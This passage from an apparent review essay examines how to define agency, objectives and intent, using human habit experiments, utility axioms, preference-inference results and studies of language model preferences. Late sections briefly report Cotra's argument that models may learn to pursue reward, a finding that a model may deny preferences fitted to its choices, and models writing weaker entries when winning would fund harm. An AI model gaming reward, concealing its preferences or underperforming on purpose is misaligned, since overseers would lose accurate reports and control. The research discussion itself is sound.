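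The best-known evidence that practice affects people in the same way comes from a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, which de Wit and colleagues describe. Thirty-one people pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos corn chips. An image on the screen showed which snack was available. Sixteen people practised for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it and went back to the keys. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

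In a field experiment by Neal and colleagues (2011), the strength of people's habit of eating popcorn at the cinema predicted how much stale popcorn they ate there, but not how much they ate in a meeting room. The experiment didn't assign people their habits, so those with stronger habits may differ from the rest in other ways. But if they liked popcorn enough to eat it stale, they should have eaten more in the meeting room too. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation, since they could taste the popcorn.

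### Five attempts to create a habit

Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by giving people more practice:

| What people did | How one result lost its value | People | Practice compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed pedals to avoid mild shocks | The experimenter disconnected one electrode | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Pressed pedals to avoid unpleasant noises | The experimenter removed one earpiece | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
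| Pressed keys to earn coins | Some coins began to cost points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Pressed keys to earn M&Ms and Fritos | They ate their fill of one snack | 64 | 1 or 3 days (about 1,900 or 8,600 presses) |
| Pressed keys to earn M&Ms and popcorn | They ate their fill of one snack | 51 | 1 or 3 days (about 2,100 or 11,400 presses) |

People adapted in all five experiments, and more practice did not reliably make them less flexible. In the shock experiment, pedal presses fell by 74% for the disconnected side but only 2% for the side that could still give a shock. Disconnecting an electrode arguably changes what the pedal does, so this was a contingency test as much as a devaluation test. In the popcorn experiment, de Wit and colleagues added a faster test in which each image appeared for only 0.8 seconds. With 27 chances for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for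 the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

These results support Kenton and colleagues' claim that people usually adapt, but they are weaker evidence that habits hardly matter. People still made some responses for things they no longer wanted, especially in the two snack experiments. Three days is also a short time to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, and in one case 254. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* also found that repetition made responses feel more automatic without making people more likely to continue them once the responses had lost their value. We can't infer much from any of these findings about habits built over years, such as driving the same way to work for ten years.

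The two snack experiments closely copied Tricomi and colleagues' study, so their results conflict with it directly. One suggested explanation was that the original participants lay in a noisy and perhaps stressful brain scanner. But Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) report in *The evaluation of devaluation* that Gera and colleagues later repeated the study in a scanner and still found no effect of practice. Pool and colleagues also found none when they ran it at several sites. The original result may therefore have been a fluke, or have depended on some detail that nobody has identified.

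### Habits or misunderstandings

Averages can hide people who do not adapt at all. When Pool et al. and Gera et al. sorted their participants by how much they had adapted, most people in both practice groups had hardly adapted. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits within a day, so further practice adds little. If they are right, "usually" is too strong, at least for this task.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think these people were pursuing a goal that the experimenters had failed to remove. Someone who has eaten enough M&Ms may still want some for later, or may press keys because sitting still is boring. To exclude such motives, they had 107 people earn gold bars and diamonds worth real money, then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. They classed 71 people as clearly sensitive to the change, and most of the other 36 also adapted somewhat. If anything, practice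 made people more flexible. Of the 52 who trained for three days, 40 were in the sensitive group, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

People who still rated the costly item as relatively pleasant adapted less. The correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.20 and 0.28 in the data from the two earlier studies. Correlations of this size suggest that failed devaluation explains some, but not necessarily all, of the apparent habits.

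Johri, Kluen and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They scanned 199 people who swiped a screen to earn gold and silver coins, one of which then lost its value. Many swiped only for the coin that was still worth something, while many others swiped equally for both. They classed 53 of the first 108 healthy people they analysed as habitual. Activity during training in the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain that other research has linked to habits, predicted a person's group with 63% accuracy. It also did better than chance on new people, which suggests that the groups didn't differ only by luck.

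Johri and colleagues argue that these people had not misunderstood the devaluation. Before the main test, participants could choose freely between the two coins, and the researchers excluded those who did not favour the valuable one, so the remaining people knew which coin was worth having. They also needed to know which swipe earned it, and the people classed as goal-directed did better when asked this. Someone who wants gold but has forgotten which swipe produces it has good reason to try both. At least some of the 53 may therefore have lacked this knowledge, and the study doesn't establish that half of informed people fail to adapt.

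### Habits under time pressure

Practice has a clearer effect when people have to hurry. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which participants learned which response went with which image, then learned that some of the pairings had changed. They had to respond exactly on the last of four tones, and the experimenters varied how long before that tone the image appeared. After 4 or 20 days of practice, people were more likely to give the old response, but only when they had little time to prepare. Several teams have since found the same dependence on preparation time.

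Rafei and colleagues checked whether time pressure also reveals habits in a devaluation test. For six days, people played a game in which a character contacted four organisations, each by either phone or bicycle, and earned time with people or in nature. Then 28 of them learned that two of the organisations now preferred the other method. When they had less than half a second to prepare, they were right on 64% of trials for those two organisations and on 89% for the unchanged ones. When they had more than 1.1 seconds, they gave their old responses about 28 percentage points less often.

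Another 29 people learned instead that the character was bored of one reward, so they should stop contacting the organisations that led to it. They held back about 83% of the time even when they had less than half a second to respond. After Rafei and colleagues corrected for a general tendency to hold back when rushed, extra time helped a little, but far less than in the other group. Refraining from a practised action seems easier than replacing it with a different one. But the experiment had no group with little practice, so it cannot show how much of either group's errors came from habit.

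These results make it unclear how the definition should treat habits. The same person, with the same information, may give the old response when she has 0.3 seconds to prepare and adapt when she has a full second. Kenton and colleagues' definition sets no time limit, but a version applied only after learning has settled would count her as an agent in both cases.

Practice can also make people less well informed. In the devaluation group, knowledge of which organisation led to which reward fell from 93% on the first day to 79% on the last. Rafei and colleagues refreshed everyone's memory before the test, but people who had forgotten more still seemed to make more errors.

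### Thermostats, frozen policies and commuters

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition to a thermostat whose heater has started to cool the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because it does not adapt, it is not an agent under their definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known how the heater would work, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

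Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies produced by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and will not adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the policy and its training together are an agent. They see this as an insight into simple agents, which owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

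A person acting from habit is briefly in the same position. Suppose a woman's office moves across town, and on the first morning she turns left at the bakery as usual. Years of commuting shaped that turn, much as training shapes a policy, and it does not respond to what she knows about the move. But the process that created her habit is part of her and still running. She will probably notice her mistake within minutes, and after a few weeks she will turn right without thinking. By this definition, she is clearly an agent over those weeks, but the first wrong turn is not a decision. Excluding that turn seems correct, because it served no aim she had that morning.

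Her turns before the move are different, even if she was thinking about something else each time. If the radio had reported a fallen tree blocking the road, she would probably have gone another way. The experiments suggest that people can usually override a practised response when they have a second or so to prepare. The definition can therefore count an automatic action as a decision, which fits the ordinary judgement that she turned left to get to work.

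Saying that people "usually" adapt thus assumes that they have enough time and attention, and that nothing else prevents them from adapting. De Wit and colleagues describe an earlier study in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were as good as other people at avoiding shocks, but after long practice pressed the pedal for a disconnected electrode more often. De Wit and colleagues suspect that such patients have weaker goal-directed control rather than stronger habits.

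"Suitably informed" is riskier, because if a defender of the definition can always say that someone who failed to adapt was not suitably informed, no experiment could count against the claim. Researchers can avoid this by checking separately, before the test, that people know what each action leads to and no longer want one of the results. If people pass both checks and still take the action that leads to the unwanted result, the definition implies that their action was not a decision. The cinema audience nearly fits this case, and it is not obviously wrong to say that they had stopped deciding to eat.

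Including the creation process causes a more serious problem, because it can change whose goal the definition finds. The chest-and-keys agent would keep walking towards keys even if touching them no longer picked them up, so by itself it does not count as an agent. It does count if its training is included, but training adapts to the reward for opening chests, so the definition would find the goal of opening chests and miss the goal of collecting keys, which is what a safety researcher most needs to know about. For people, the creation process includes evolution. If evolution is included, a couple who decide not to have children would appear to be pursuing genetic fitness. The definition can recognise the couple's own goals only because they can also adapt by themselves.

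### Language models that adapt without retraining

An agent built from a language model also has frozen weights while it works, but it can adapt mid-task. If it reads that a command now deletes files instead of saving them, it can use a different one. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition to describe such systems. To have what they call *functional agency*, a system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes.

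Miehling and colleagues treat each requirement as a matter of degree. A thermostat has no model of outcomes and cannot adapt. A language model adapts to its context without changing its parameters, while an advanced robotic gripper can update its parameters after a failed grasp. People can also reconsider how they learn, for example by giving up trial and error and looking for a rule. Miehling and colleagues say language models have only correlations between prompts and responses, not a model of what actions cause. That describes a language model by itself, but an agent that runs a command and reads the error message can also observe what its actions do.

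Whether a language-model agent adapts its policy depends on how broadly "policy" is defined. If the policy is a rule that maps everything the model has read to its next action, the warning about the command is another input, and the policy never changes. That argument would also disqualify people as agents, because the commuter may have had a fixed rule all along, such as "turn left unless the radio reports a blocked road". Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people respond when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. By the same standard, a language-model agent that switches commands because of the warning is an agent in that episode, even though its weights are frozen. The chest-and-keys agent has no comparable way to learn that keys no longer work.

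Switching commands could still be a reaction to the wording of the warning. An evaluator could test this by telling the agent that a backup will preserve the file whichever command it uses. If the agent was avoiding the deleting command only to protect the file, it should no longer favor either command. An agent that fails to adapt is as hard to interpret as the people who swiped for both coins, because it may have overlooked the warning or not believed it. The evaluator should first ask it what each command does.

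## Objectives defined as utility functions

Kenton and colleagues' proof assumes that agents maximise expected utility, and most of the other definitions so far describe a goal as a utility function but leave open whether people have one. Economists have worked out exactly when a utility function describes someone's choices. If having an objective means making choices that a utility function describes, people may have no objectives, or everything may have one, depending on how strictly we read the requirement.

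### From choices to a utility function

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions, usually called axioms, on a person's preferences among gambles:

- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B for her, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B.
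- *Independence*: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance p of A, and otherwise C, to the same chance p of B, and otherwise C.

They proved that if her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function only describes her preferences, and she doesn't have to calculate anything, so this is a behavioural definition of an objective.

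The usual argument for transitivity is that breaking it costs money. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each swap to the option she prefers, and after three swaps she would have what she started with and three fewer pennies.

Economists have a similar test for ordinary purchases, the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP). A shopper's purchase reveals that she likes it at least as much as anything else she could have bought for the same money or less. If more is always better for her, she must like her purchase strictly more than anything that would have cost less. GARP requires that these inferences never contradict each other, either directly or through a chain of purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function fits all of them.

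Suppose a man buys apples and pears on two Saturdays:

| Price of an apple and a pear | What he bought | Cost | What he could have bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 and €2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | €10 | 4 apples, 2 pears | €8 |
| €2 and €1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | €10 | 2 apples, 4 pears | €8 |

On the first Saturday, he could have bought the other basket and €2 of extra fruit, so he must prefer the basket with more pears. By the same reasoning, his second purchase shows he prefers the basket with more apples, so no single utility function over apples and pears fits both purchases.

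Afriat's *efficiency index* measures how serious such contradictions are. It is the largest number e between 0 and 1 for which the contradictions disappear when every budget is multiplied by e. If e is 0.9, the man's budget is €9 each week, the other basket is still cheaper, and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, his budget is €8, which is exactly what the other basket costs, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference. His index is therefore 0.8. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) interprets the index as a measure of how much a person overspends for the utility they reach. On this interpretation, the man spent €10 each week to reach a level of utility he could have reached for €8.

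He may have had a good reason, such as a guest on the first Saturday who loved pears. In that case, his preferences changed for a reason the model leaves out, and concluding from the contradiction that he had no objective would be a false exclusion.

### How consistent people are

The best-known evidence that people violate transitivity comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky published in 1969. Its five gambles offered bigger prizes with smaller chances of winning, ranging in modern money from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. The chances in neighbouring gambles differed by only 1/24, so a person might ignore the difference and take the bigger prize, but prefer the better odds when comparing the two extremes, which would create a cycle. From 18 volunteers, Tversky selected eight who seemed prone to this and had them choose 20 times between each pair of gambles. He counted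 someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it most of the time, and concluded that people's preferences could be intransitive.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this method can find a cycle in preferences that are transitive but vary. They imagine a professor who meets her student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is nearest to where she has just taught. She has a clear ranking every day, but it changes with the building she teaches in, so she may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

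They therefore check whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the choices. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, any such mixture must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The professor passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague fails if he chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though his majority choices look transitive.

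Only one of Tversky's eight participants failed this test by more than chance could explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected in advance, using three sets of gambles. One student clearly failed on two of the sets, and nobody else clearly failed on any. *Risky decision making* reports that other attempts also failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. Transitivity therefore gives little reason to exclude people, although the mixture test allows a person to have a different utility function at every choice.

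The independence axiom is harder to reconcile with human choices. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that violates it, now called the Allais paradox. Daniel Kahneman and Tversky tested a version with smaller sums on 72 people in *Prospect Theory* (1979). When offered either 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, 82% took the certain money. When offered either a 33% chance of 2,500 or a 34% chance of 2,400, 83% took the chance of 2,500.

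If we set the utility of winning nothing at 0, the first choice implies that

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400),

and therefore that 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). The second choice implies the reverse. No utility function over amounts of money fits both, so a definition that required one would deny that most of these people had an objective, though they obviously wanted to win money. Random mistakes can't easily explain a pattern that most people share.

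The efficiency index is a less demanding test because it allows for small inconsistencies. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) applied it to 1,182 Dutch adults. Each adult divided points between two accounts 25 times, at varying prices, knowing that a computer would pay out one of the accounts at random. Their average index was 0.881, compared with 0.954 for 93 students and staff at Berkeley who made 50 choices each in an earlier experiment. Among the Dutch adults, a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This link remained after the researchers took income and education into account, which suggests that the index measures something about how well people make decisions.

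A high score doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. Someone who always puts every point into the same account scores a perfect 1, even when that account is the more expensive one, and 29 of the participants did almost that. A machine stuck on one account would also score 1. To detect such cases, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with a mirror image in which the two accounts were swapped. Both accounts were equally likely to pay out, so a person who cared only about money should have been just as consistent across the combined set. The average index fell to 0.733. This check rules out the stuck machine, but it assumes that people care about money and not about which account it comes from.

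### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

One way to make the Allais choices consistent is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 2,400 may feel much worse than winning nothing in a gamble one was likely to lose. If these count as different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and a person who dislikes regret can make both common choices while maximising expected utility. Similarly, the man's fruit purchases make sense if "pears with a guest" and "pears alone" are different outcomes.

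These descriptions seem reasonable, but it is hard to say where to stop. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah pointed out that if an outcome is a complete history of what happens, including the system's own actions, any behaviour maximises some utility function. Let U be 1 for every history in which the system always acts as it in fact would, and 0 for all others. Then whatever the system does has the highest possible utility. Shah gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. A rock also maximises a utility function, one that rewards lying still. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour, since for any given history there is a utility function that ranks it above all others.

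A strict reading of "maximises a utility function", in which outcomes are amounts of money, therefore excludes most of Kahneman and Tversky's participants, while the loosest reading includes rocks. A compromise would allow the utility function to depend on the state of the world but not on how it came about. But this would misdescribe the man who returns a borrowed book because he promised to, since he does care how things came about. The same choice arises for the predictive tests discussed earlier, which exclude rocks only because an observer restricts the list of goals.

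Shah criticized the argument that any advanced AI must pursue goals, because one with incoherent preferences would waste resources. Grace (2021) defends a weaker version in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. If a creature already cares about some outcomes, inconsistent choices leave it worse off by its own standards, so it has a reason to become more consistent. For example, if the man with the fruit noticed that he was wasting €2 a week, he would probably change what he bought. This is a plausible prediction about creatures with aims, but we can't use it to determine which things have aims, because it assumes that the creature already cares about something.

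### One policy, many goals

Even if we know that a person has a goal, her behaviour may not show what it is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns R into a policy and includes all her biases and weaknesses. An observer who knows her complete policy π has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

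The trouble is that every R belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that outputs π whatever the goal. The dieter from the discussion of prediction shows how many stories fit. Suppose she says she wants to keep her diet but orders dessert whenever she sees a menu:

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| To keep the diet | She pursues her goal but gives in when she sees dessert |
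| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the action that serves her goal best |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She always takes the action that serves her goal worst |
| Nothing | She behaves this way whatever her goal is |
| To break the diet | She reverses her goal, then decides as in the first row |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't separate them. Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring the simplest pair favours the wrong ones. Any program that produces the correct pair needs only a few more lines to apply the planner to the goal, which yields her policy, and a few more to turn that policy into the pair in the fourth row. That pair can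 therefore never be much more complicated than the correct one.

It is probably much simpler than the correct pair, which has to record exactly how she is biased. A correct planner would have to include, for instance, that people will pay more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security number, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish the first row from the last, since reversing a goal twice takes almost no extra code. The formal result depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the correct pair is very short, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would have this feature.

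This matters for an AI system that tries to help her by working out what she wants. If the system makes no assumptions about how rational she is, then whatever it does, her behaviour is consistent with some goal under which the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that no observation can supply these. A common assumption is that people choose good options more often than bad ones and err at random. This works for a person who occasionally presses the wrong button, but the dieter's lapses are systematic, so the assumption would wrongly imply that she prefers dessert. Some researchers instead model particular weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and infer a person's preferences and weaknesses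 together.

She may also tell a friend that she regrets the dessert, or pay in advance for a clinic that serves none. The theorem covers her complete policy, including her speech, so an observer who treats her regret as a sign of error is making another normative assumption. It is a good one, and people seem to share many like it, since they often agree about what others want. But when Paul Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox in 1974, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

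The result therefore shows that a definition based only on behaviour and simplicity can't identify people's goals, not that people have none. Evidence from inside the brain might do better, because the five descriptions of the dieter involve different processes even though they produce the same actions. Using that evidence would mean returning to structural definitions, and to the unresolved dispute about whether the brain computes values at all.

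### Preferences that are incomplete

Another response is to drop completeness, the requirement that a person can compare any two options. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job in Lisbon and a job near her elderly mother, and can't say that either is better. If she were indifferent, an extra €500 a year would make her choose Lisbon, but for most people it would not settle the choice. She seems neither to prefer one job nor to be indifferent between them, which violates completeness but is hardly a reason to say that she has no objectives.

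Economists can represent her with several utility functions instead of one. She prefers one option to another only if all her functions rank it higher. Suppose one function reflects her career and another her family:

| Option | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 10 | 3 |
| Lisbon with €500 more | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| Near her mother | 4 | 9 |

She prefers Lisbon with the extra money to Lisbon without it, since both numbers are higher. She has no preference between the job near her mother and either of these. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth compared such a person to a committee that makes a change only when every member agrees.

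The standard objection is that she could lose money. She might swap the better-paid Lisbon job for the one near her mother, then swap that for the original Lisbon job, and end up €500 a year worse off. Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Wentworth and David Lorell objected in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that the committee's members could often all gain by agreeing in advance how to settle such cases, so incomplete preferences may tend to become complete. People may do some of this when they adopt rules such as "family comes first". But the human check concerns people's actual preferences, and completeness still excludes many of them.

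Incomplete preferences also affect how we interpret experiments. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that Tversky's participants had to pick a gamble every time, so they couldn't report indifference or a lack of preference. If the woman had to choose a job on ten different days, she might give inconsistent answers without having contradictory preferences.

### Which objective a person has

So far, we have assumed that there is one correct answer to the question of what a person wants. Consider a man who has smoked for 20 years, buys a packet every morning, and wishes he could stop. There are at least four candidates for his objective:

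| Candidate | What it implies about his smoking |
|---|---|
| Genetic fitness | It is bad only as far as it costs him descendants |
| The reward signals in his brain | It is good, because nicotine strengthens them |
| What he reveals by his choices | He prefers cigarettes to the money they cost |
| The values he endorses on reflection | It is bad, and he should stop |

Genetic fitness helps explain why a smoker's brain responds to nicotine, but he isn't trying to maximise it. His choices predict what he will buy tomorrow, but as Armstrong and Mindermann remark, failing to reach a goal within one's power doesn't show that one wanted to fail. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar case, an addict who wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. A definition that finds only the desire for the drug misses the second desire, and Frankfurt thought the capacity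 for such conflict was essential to being a person.

Endorsed values seem the best guide for anyone who wants to help the smoker, but they are also the least stable candidate, since even the order of the questions can change what people say they value. A definition that attributes a single utility function to him must use one of these candidates, and the right choice depends on whether we want to predict his behavior or help him.

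The relation between reward and goals is especially controversial because developers train AI systems with reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't assume a trained system wants reward. During training, reward changes a network's weights in ways that make it more likely to repeat rewarded behavior. This doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone pursue it. Human behavior provides some support for this view. A woman who has never taken heroin may refuse it because she expects it to be intensely rewarding.

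Turner and Quintin Pope developed this idea in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). A *shard* is a set of influences on decisions that past reward has strengthened and that become active in situations like those in which the reward came. If a baby tastes juice and the sweetness triggers reward, she becomes more likely to reach for juice when she sees it. As she grows up, the same shard begins to influence her plans, for example by making her walk to the kitchen to get juice. An adult has many shards that compete to influence her decisions, which can be compromises between them. A utility function describes these decisions only approximately.

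This fits some of the awkward cases well. The dieter who keeps her diet when she eats alone but breaks it with friends could have one shard for health and another for company, and we would not need to decide which is her real goal. There is also some evidence of this structure in an artificial network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes. It sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner, where the cheese had been during training. They found 11 internal channels that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing them.

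The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that the theory gives genes too small a role. Twin studies suggest that genes explain much of why people differ in their political and religious attitudes, and that growing up in the same family explains much less. Genes could still have this effect by changing what each brain finds rewarding, so the objection challenges the theory's account of where values come from more than its claim that values depend on context. In another 2022 reply, Nate Soares doubted that developers could use the theory to give an AI the values they want, partly because a system's shards may change unpredictably once the system can reflect on itself.

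Turner's argument about reward is also limited, because it shows only that a trained system need not want reward, and some still might. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model that understands its own training may learn to do whatever earns reward, because this works even where human evaluators make mistakes. Shard theory is compatible with that, since wanting reward could be a shard like any other. This flexibility is a weakness in a definition. Without limits on the number of shards or what activates them, one could describe any behaviour as the product of shards, just as one can always find a utility function that fits it.

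### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Researchers have recently applied the economists' tests to language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) that varies from one choice to the next, with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

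Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x is better by 1 on average and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better, and fewer than 1% of the triples sampled from the largest models formed preference cycles. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found few cycles when models chose between investments, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.

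Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, respond that one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices, and that the test is whether it extends to new ones. They took 100 of the statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. So when each of the seven versions was compared with the same alternative, the model's preference for the statement should never have fallen as the statement improved. On average, this held in only 59.5% of cases, although the same models nearly always chose the better version when comparing two versions directly.

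The test is demanding because a single small dip counts as a failure, and the models' choices did mostly move in the right direction. Some dips may also come from options that a model can't compare, as with the woman's two jobs. Without scores from people on the same test, we can't say whether 59.5% is low by human standards. The results are stronger evidence against the claim that coherence grows with scale. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3%, below the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini at 54.1%. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

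Averaging made the professor's choices look cyclical when they were not, but combining many answers can also make a model look more coherent than it is. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of questions. The models' majority choices formed a consistent ranking in 60% of sets. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models seemed to have clear and very similar rankings, but for three of them, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets.

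Averaging over both orders of the options can also mislead researchers, because a model that always picks the first option will seem indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found that some models choose by position, regardless of content. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing a model's deployment context changed which countries it favoured.

Perhaps models resemble the professor and switch between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found cycles in seven models that no single ranking with random noise could explain, and a mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. On dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to 4.89, compared with 2.57 for human answers. But the human answers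 came from many people, so they don't show that one person has several rankings. Wasson and colleagues found that only 22% of their sets satisfied the exact conditions for a mixture of rankings. The two findings are compatible, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking without meeting those conditions. Together they suggest that several rankings are only part of the explanation.

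Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what had been promised. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

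The models could have done better work, since entries written with a direct request for effort won 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no such consequence. A person might sincerely prefer that a charity save more lives and still not write a better essay when doing so would help, especially if she was already doing her best or doubted that the sponsor would pay. Zhou and Ackerman's result therefore doesn't show that the models' preferences are unreal. But developers can't use the utilities fitted to a model's choices between hypothetical outcomes to predict what it will work towards.

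## Intent defined by what would have made another action as good

A utility function ranks outcomes, but it does not identify which effects of an action a person intended. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends the payout but not the loss of the car, though he foresees both. Courts rely on distinctions like this. Many definitions of deception also require an intention to deceive, so researchers need to define intent before they can apply those definitions to an AI system.

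*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intent on whether the person would still have had reason to act if the outcome had been going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps this idea but changes how the definition picks out particular outcomes. Bob's case is one of the examples in the 2024 paper.

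### The arson case in numbers

In its simplest form, the definition says that an agent intends an outcome o of its action a if guaranteeing o under some other action a′ would make a′ just as good for the agent:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′ with o guaranteed),

where EU is expected utility as the agent sees it. Suppose the garage is worth 20 to Bob and the insurer will pay 50, so burning it gains him 30. His only alternative is to leave it alone.

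| What we guarantee if Bob leaves the garage alone | Value of leaving it alone | Value of burning it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 30 | Bob burns it |
| The payout | 50 | 30 | He intends the payout |
| The loss of Alice's car | 0 | 30 | The loss is a side effect |
| A fire in the garage | 30 | 30 | He intends the fire |

The last row shows that Bob intends the fire as a means to the money, because he would collect the same 30 without striking a match if lightning were going to burn the garage. The verdict on the car would be the same even if Bob felt bad about it, because its loss would lower both values equally and he would still prefer to burn the garage.

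### Several reasons and particular circumstances

This simple form fails when someone acts for more than one reason. Suppose Bob hates Alice, and destroying her car is worth 25 to him. Burning the garage is now worth 55 to him. If the payout came anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth only 50, so he would still burn it to destroy the car. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth only 25, so he would still burn it for the money. The simple form therefore implies that he intends neither to get the payout nor to destroy the car.

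Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already adopted a remedy, which is to guarantee several outcomes together. An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set whose guarantee would make the alternative as good as the chosen action, provided that no smaller part of the set would do. Guaranteeing both the payout and the loss of the car makes leaving the garage alone worth 75, and neither is enough by itself, so Bob intends both. If destroying the car were worth only 5 to him, the payout alone would be enough, and the car's destruction would be a welcome side effect. The verdict changes when the car's destruction is worth more than 20 to him, which seems a sensible threshold because above it he would sacrifice the garage just to destroy the car.

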